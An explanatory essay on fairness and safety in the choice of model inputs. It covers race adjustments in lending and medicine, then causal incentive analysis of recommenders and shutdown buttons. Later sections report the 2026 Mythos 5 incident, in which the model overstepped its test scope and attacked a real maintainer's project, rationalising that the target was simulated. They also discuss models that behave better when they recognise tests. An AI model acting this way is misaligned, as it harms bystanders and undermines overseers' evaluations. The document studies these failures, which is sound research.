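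Leaving out S can increase disparities. Suppose the expected cost in the insurance example is instead 10 + 10X − 6S, so that S lowers the cost. With both inputs, each group pays 12 on average. If the insurer leaves out S, the second group pays about 3.8 more on average than the first, because more of its members have the risk factor and their prices no longer fully reflect the lower cost associated with S. Averaging S out widens the gap to 6. Neither method reliably makes average prices equal.

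### Medicine

In medicine, using race as an input can affect who gets treatment, and a higher estimate can delay it. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 got about 21 and couldn't start building up waiting time yet.

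*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates of kidney function with direct measurements. The table shows the typical error, and a positive number means the equation made kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
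| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| New equation estimated without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the race term treats everyone as if they weren't Black, so all the new error falls on Black patients. Estimating a new equation without race splits the error between the groups, as leaving out S did for the insurer. Another version that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, was more accurate and had a smaller difference between the groups. Better measurements can therefore provide much of the information that race had provided.

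The US transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function in 2022, and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 candidates had gained an average of about two years of waiting time. Because kidneys are scarce, these gains also moved other patients down the list. Removing the race adjustment lowers Black patients' estimated kidney function, which can harm them too, for example by ruling out some drugs or preventing them from donating a kidney to a relative.

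Equations for lung function had a similar adjustment, which set a lower normal range for Black patients. *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of US doctors switching to a single range for everyone. About 12.5 million people would move into or out of the category of impaired breathing. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. The switch could also disqualify some Black workers from jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, disease and death about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

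Including race in a model can also help Black patients by making up for poorer data about them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. Self-reported family history of cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants, possibly because their reports were less complete or accurate. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

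These cases don't support one rule for all of medicine. Designers need to know what the race term stands in for in each model and whether a higher or lower score benefits the patient. Removing race can't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. A widely used US algorithm for allocating extra care had no race input, but it used past spending as a measure of need and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

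### What the law forbids

US lending law bans the use of race and sex in credit decisions, and lenders generally can't even collect this information for loans other than mortgages. Courts call the direct use of a protected attribute disparate treatment. They have also interpreted the lending laws as prohibiting disparate impact, which arises when a neutral rule harms one group without a good business reason. Coots and colleagues point out that these two prohibitions can conflict, because using race or sex to correct a disparate impact would be disparate treatment.

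In April 2025, an executive order told US federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority in enforcement. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither step permits lenders to use race or sex as an input.

Employment law also forbids decisions based on race or sex, with narrow exceptions. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits what governments can do, but legal scholars disagree about whether it allows averaging. Yang and Dobbie argue that it does, because the method uses race only to stop race from affecting predictions. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts would probably treat many fairness corrections as affirmative action, since the case law on university admissions rejects fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. The Supreme Court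 has since become stricter, ruling in 2023 against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Medicine has no equally simple ban. A 2024 federal rule required health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

A Court of Justice ruling has barred insurers in the EU from charging men and women different premiums since December 2012. EU data-protection law generally forbids organisations to process data that reveals race, religion or health, unless an exception applies, but this ban doesn't cover data about sex. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process this restricted data to detect and correct bias, if other data isn't enough and they follow strict safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to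 other AI systems.

### The case for leaving them out

People may object to the use of race even when it makes a prediction more accurate. A loan applicant can reasonably expect a lender to judge their own finances, not the repayment record of other people of their race. Starr (2023) notes in *Statistical Discrimination* that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let statistical generalisations about groups justify discrimination against individuals. Starr's examples of violations of this principle include diagnostic tools that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms.

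This objection is strong in the audit by Coots and colleagues, where a lender that used race would charge Black borrowers more than other applicants with the same financial records. Coots and colleagues suggest some of the difference in risk may come from unequal access to family or friends who can help in a crisis. Charging people more for that could deepen a disadvantage they didn't choose.

Excluding race also guards against its misuse. US lenders once discriminated openly, and Gillis cites federal maps that gave the lowest rating to areas with even a small Black population. If the law allowed race as an input for good purposes, regulators would have to judge whether each lender's purpose was good, which is much harder than checking whether race is on a list of inputs.

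But that check can't detect proxies. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other inputs fully reveal an attribute, a model can reproduce any rule that uses the attribute. Gillis therefore wants regulators to test lenders' results as well as their inputs. The profit test is one way to do this and needs only repayment records and borrowers' demographic data.

Such tests are easier if someone is allowed to hold that data. An independent auditor could hold it, so that the lender decides on each loan without access to the applicant's race or sex. The auditor could then discover that the lender overcharges women. The lender would still have to correct the problem without using sex as an input, and Coots and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find other inputs that would correct it.

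## Does withholding hazardous information make a system safer?

A lender that never sees an applicant's race can still treat applicants differently by race through proxies. Withholding information for safety has another weakness, because a system can change things it never observes. A recommender with no data on its users' opinions can still shift those opinions with the posts it picks.

### Responding and controlling

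*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) separates the variables an agent responds to from those it controls. In its example, a lecturer who wants good test results must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can't change the number of graduate students in the class, but knows this number and should take it into account because it affects attendance. The lecturer can't observe attendance in advance but can change it by putting the lecture online. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can neither foresee nor prevent it.

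The graduate students have a response incentive, the property that the graph tests for a known causal graph can detect. Attendance has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. Let o be what the agent observes and U its utility. A variable X has this incentive if, for every optimal policy π, there is some alternative decision d for which

E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o].

U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Suppose a lecturer gives a lecture offline, and d is to give it online. Then U_{X_d} is what the test results would be if attendance fell to the level of an online lecture but the lecture stayed offline. If those results would differ from the actual ones, the decision affects the results partly by controlling attendance.

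The graph test for this incentive is short. It can exist in some environment that fits the graph if and only if there is a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility.

No arrow into the decision appears in this path. Withholding an observation deletes only arrows into the decision, so it can't remove the path.

The test also excludes variables that the agent would benefit from controlling but can't. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but if no move can cause the resignation, the program has no incentive to control it.

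### A recommender that can't see opinions

In the recommendation example from Everitt and colleagues, posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility. If emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, the agent may gain by making users more emotional. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

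A hypothetical case shows what hiding users' opinions from a recommender would achieve. Half the users lean left and half lean right, and the recommender chooses one feed for each user. Calm feeds and tailored polarising feeds each come in a left and a right version, while a general polarising feed works equally well on everyone. The table shows how many posts out of 100 a user clicks on.

| Feed | User on the matching side | User on the other side | Average |
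|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, tailored | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Polarising, tailored | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Polarising, general | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A recommender that observes which way each user leans chooses the tailored polarising feed and gets 80 clicks per user. If designers hide users' leanings, it can no longer target either side, so its best choice is the general polarising feed, which gets 50. Clicks fall by 30 per user, but the recommender still polarises everyone.

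Hiding users' opinions can even make matters worse. If the tailored polarising feed didn't exist, a recommender that saw each user's opinion would choose the calm feed, because it would get 60 clicks and the untailored polarising feed only 50. A recommender that couldn't see opinions would get only 40 clicks on average from the calm feed, so it would choose the polarising one.

Withholding information can help more when an agent acts several times, a case the graph test for a single decision doesn't cover. An agent might shift a user's opinion now only because it will read that opinion later and choose posts to suit it. Hiding the opinion from the later decision removes that incentive. But the agent still has an incentive to shift opinions when the change leads directly to more clicks.

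Everitt and colleagues instead change the objective, rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Suppose that users whose opinions hadn't changed would click on 30 of the general polarising posts, and on 40 of the tailored ones if these matched their side or 10 if they didn't. The calm feed now scores highest whether or not the recommender sees opinions, with 60 predicted clicks if it does and 40 if it doesn't. Seeing opinions now helps the recommender do what the designers intended, so they have a reason to restore its access to them.

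The remedy depends on how the prediction model is trained. If the model learned from people who had already read many of the recommender's posts, its predictions would include the effects of polarisation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered alone. Regularly retraining the model on the same users could also bring the problem back, because today's posts can change those users' opinions, which would affect the next version of the model and so the recommender's future reward.

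*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* adds that removing a system's incentive to influence one variable achieves little if the system still has an incentive to influence a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change users' opinions may still have one to keep them on the site longer, and the same posts might do both.

The recommender may also shift opinions by accident. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a broader term, impact incentive, that includes an agent's influence on a variable even when that influence is a side effect that brings it no reward. For example, a calm feed that shows people only their own side could slowly make them more partisan. If the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, it no longer gains reward from this effect, but it isn't penalized for it either.

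### Systems that know little about people

Designers could go further and build systems that know little about people in general. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that researchers should put more effort into this approach. They use "human models" to mean models of people's values, preferences or approval, and of how people think and behave.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system has no information about them. Suppose an advanced AI system designs a city's transport network, and people review the design. If the system has no information about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them is probably good, but a system that has learned what reviewers approve of may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the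 subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

In a hypothetical example, half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so about 82% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns to present bad designs so well that reviewers approve 80% of them, only about 53% of the approved designs are good, although the system's designs are no worse than before.

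Limiting a system's knowledge doesn't fully remove the selection pressure towards mistakes that reviewers miss. When reviewers reject a design, engineers change the system and try again, which still favours systems whose mistakes go unnoticed. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout the system's search for a design.

They also argue that human models make the worst accidents worse. If a programming error reverses a system's objective, the result is more dangerous when the objective concerns human welfare than when it concerns puzzles. A system that understands psychology is better at hiding its activities and manipulating its overseers. And if a system accurately represents the things people value and tries to protect them, someone could extort the system by threatening them.

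Two of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to raise this risk only slightly.

They also acknowledge the costs. A system that only proves theorems or designs materials is safer to check, but it isn't obvious how to use its work to make the future better. Many useful tasks involve people, including the transport network, which has to suit its passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. People also leave out things they care about when they write down an objective, and a system that knows nothing about people can't infer what is missing. Finally, a system without human models may perform worse than its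 competitors.

If people supervise how a system reasons, and training rewards it for satisfying them, the system will learn about them. Designers may therefore have to choose between limiting what a system learns about its overseers and letting them supervise it closely.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest ways around some of these problems. Several safety methods that rely on human feedback might also work with feedback from an independent algorithm. Training in computer-generated virtual worlds should teach a system less about people than training on human text and video. They don't consider their case decisive, but they conclude that designers should decide early whether a system should model humans, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good.

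Today's leading language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so the argument applies better to specialised systems. Even there, limiting a system's knowledge of people protects them less if the system learns from their reactions. The recommender in the table, for example, can discover by trying both that polarising posts get 50 clicks and calm ones 40, without any theory of psychology.

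### Inputs a safe policy must use

Safety sometimes requires a policy to depend on an input, since a system that can't observe a shutdown command can't obey it.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for every box it moves, and a button on the wall tells its software to stop. The robot could earn more by stacking boxes in front of the button. The path is

stacking → button pressed → boxes moved,

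so the robot has an incentive to control the button even if it can't tell whether anyone has pressed it. Hiding the button's state would leave that incentive in place and make it impossible for the robot to stop when asked. Designers want the opposite combination, in which the robot responds to the button but gains nothing by influencing it.

Responding to a shutdown button isn't enough to make a system safe either, since a robot could respond by driving away. Carey notes that a system might also influence whether anyone gives the shutdown instruction, or make copies of itself that stay active after it stops. Carey proves that, in a family of simplified shutdown problems, a system won't harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. No choice of inputs for the system can meet the last condition, because it concerns the overseer.

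### Facts that changed the answers but not the actions

Giving a policy an important input doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The conditions were unusually permissive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

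In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, the model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 facts, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from there in a simulation without internet access.

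The model continued with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But the information had reached the model and changed its answers. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

The researchers then added a section explicitly forbidding the model to attack, and it attacked in only three of 25 samples. This had far more effect than the facts that should have made a prohibition unnecessary. Three attacks is still worrying, though Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally appear in a model's instructions rather than in a summary of its work.

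Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of being an AI, although many human programmers use them. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had put too much weight on completing tasks, but their evidence for that cause is indirect. Anthropic's own investigation of several incidents found a similar bias in Claude models, which tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

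Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Questioning a model is therefore a poor way to find out which inputs its actions depend on. All the tests involved cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show how the models would behave in other kinds of work.

### Cues that reveal a test

Evaluators test a model to learn how it will behave in use, which works only if its behaviour doesn't depend on signs that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of safety tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. The tests would show a 3% misbehaviour rate, but the rate in real use, where those signs are absent, would be 30%. A test cue is therefore a dangerous kind of spurious input, because the good behaviour that accompanies it during evaluation may disappear when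 the cue does.

This makes it hard to interpret the apparent progress since Mythos 5. In a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 carried an attack through to the last stage in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models said so much more often. An alignment test checks whether a model respects its limits. The newer models may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests, and the researchers can't say which.

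Cues can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat this misbehaviour as important evidence. Some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are in real use, and the July incident involved a real maintainer.

If engineers remove the cues that reveal a test, a capable model may still infer them from what remains, much as it infers gender from a résumé without a name. In the larger evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions, which another model was generating, were fabricated. Engineers could also try to project the idea of being tested out of a model's activations, but traces of a concept often survive such edits.

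Some cues are part of the test itself, because a test of whether a model will misuse an opportunity has to offer it one. Suppose one task in 1,000 is such a test, and an equally tempting opportunity comes up in one real task in 10,000. About 91% of the opportunities the model encounters are then tests, so an opportunity is strong evidence of a test, however realistic the details are. Evaluators could lower this figure by making tests rarer or by using situations common in real work, but they would then find rare misbehaviour more slowly.

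Designers also can't simply train a model to ignore all evidence about whether its surroundings are real. In a security exercise, a model may attack the simulated machines it has permission to attack, but it must leave real bystanders alone. To tell them apart, it needs evidence about who is real, and that evidence also helps it recognise a test. It would be safer for the model to treat anyone it might affect as real unless its instructions clearly say otherwise. This rule doesn't require the model to be unaware of tests, but Mythos 5's behaviour shows how easily a model can find reasons not to follow such a rule. UK AISI therefore says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.
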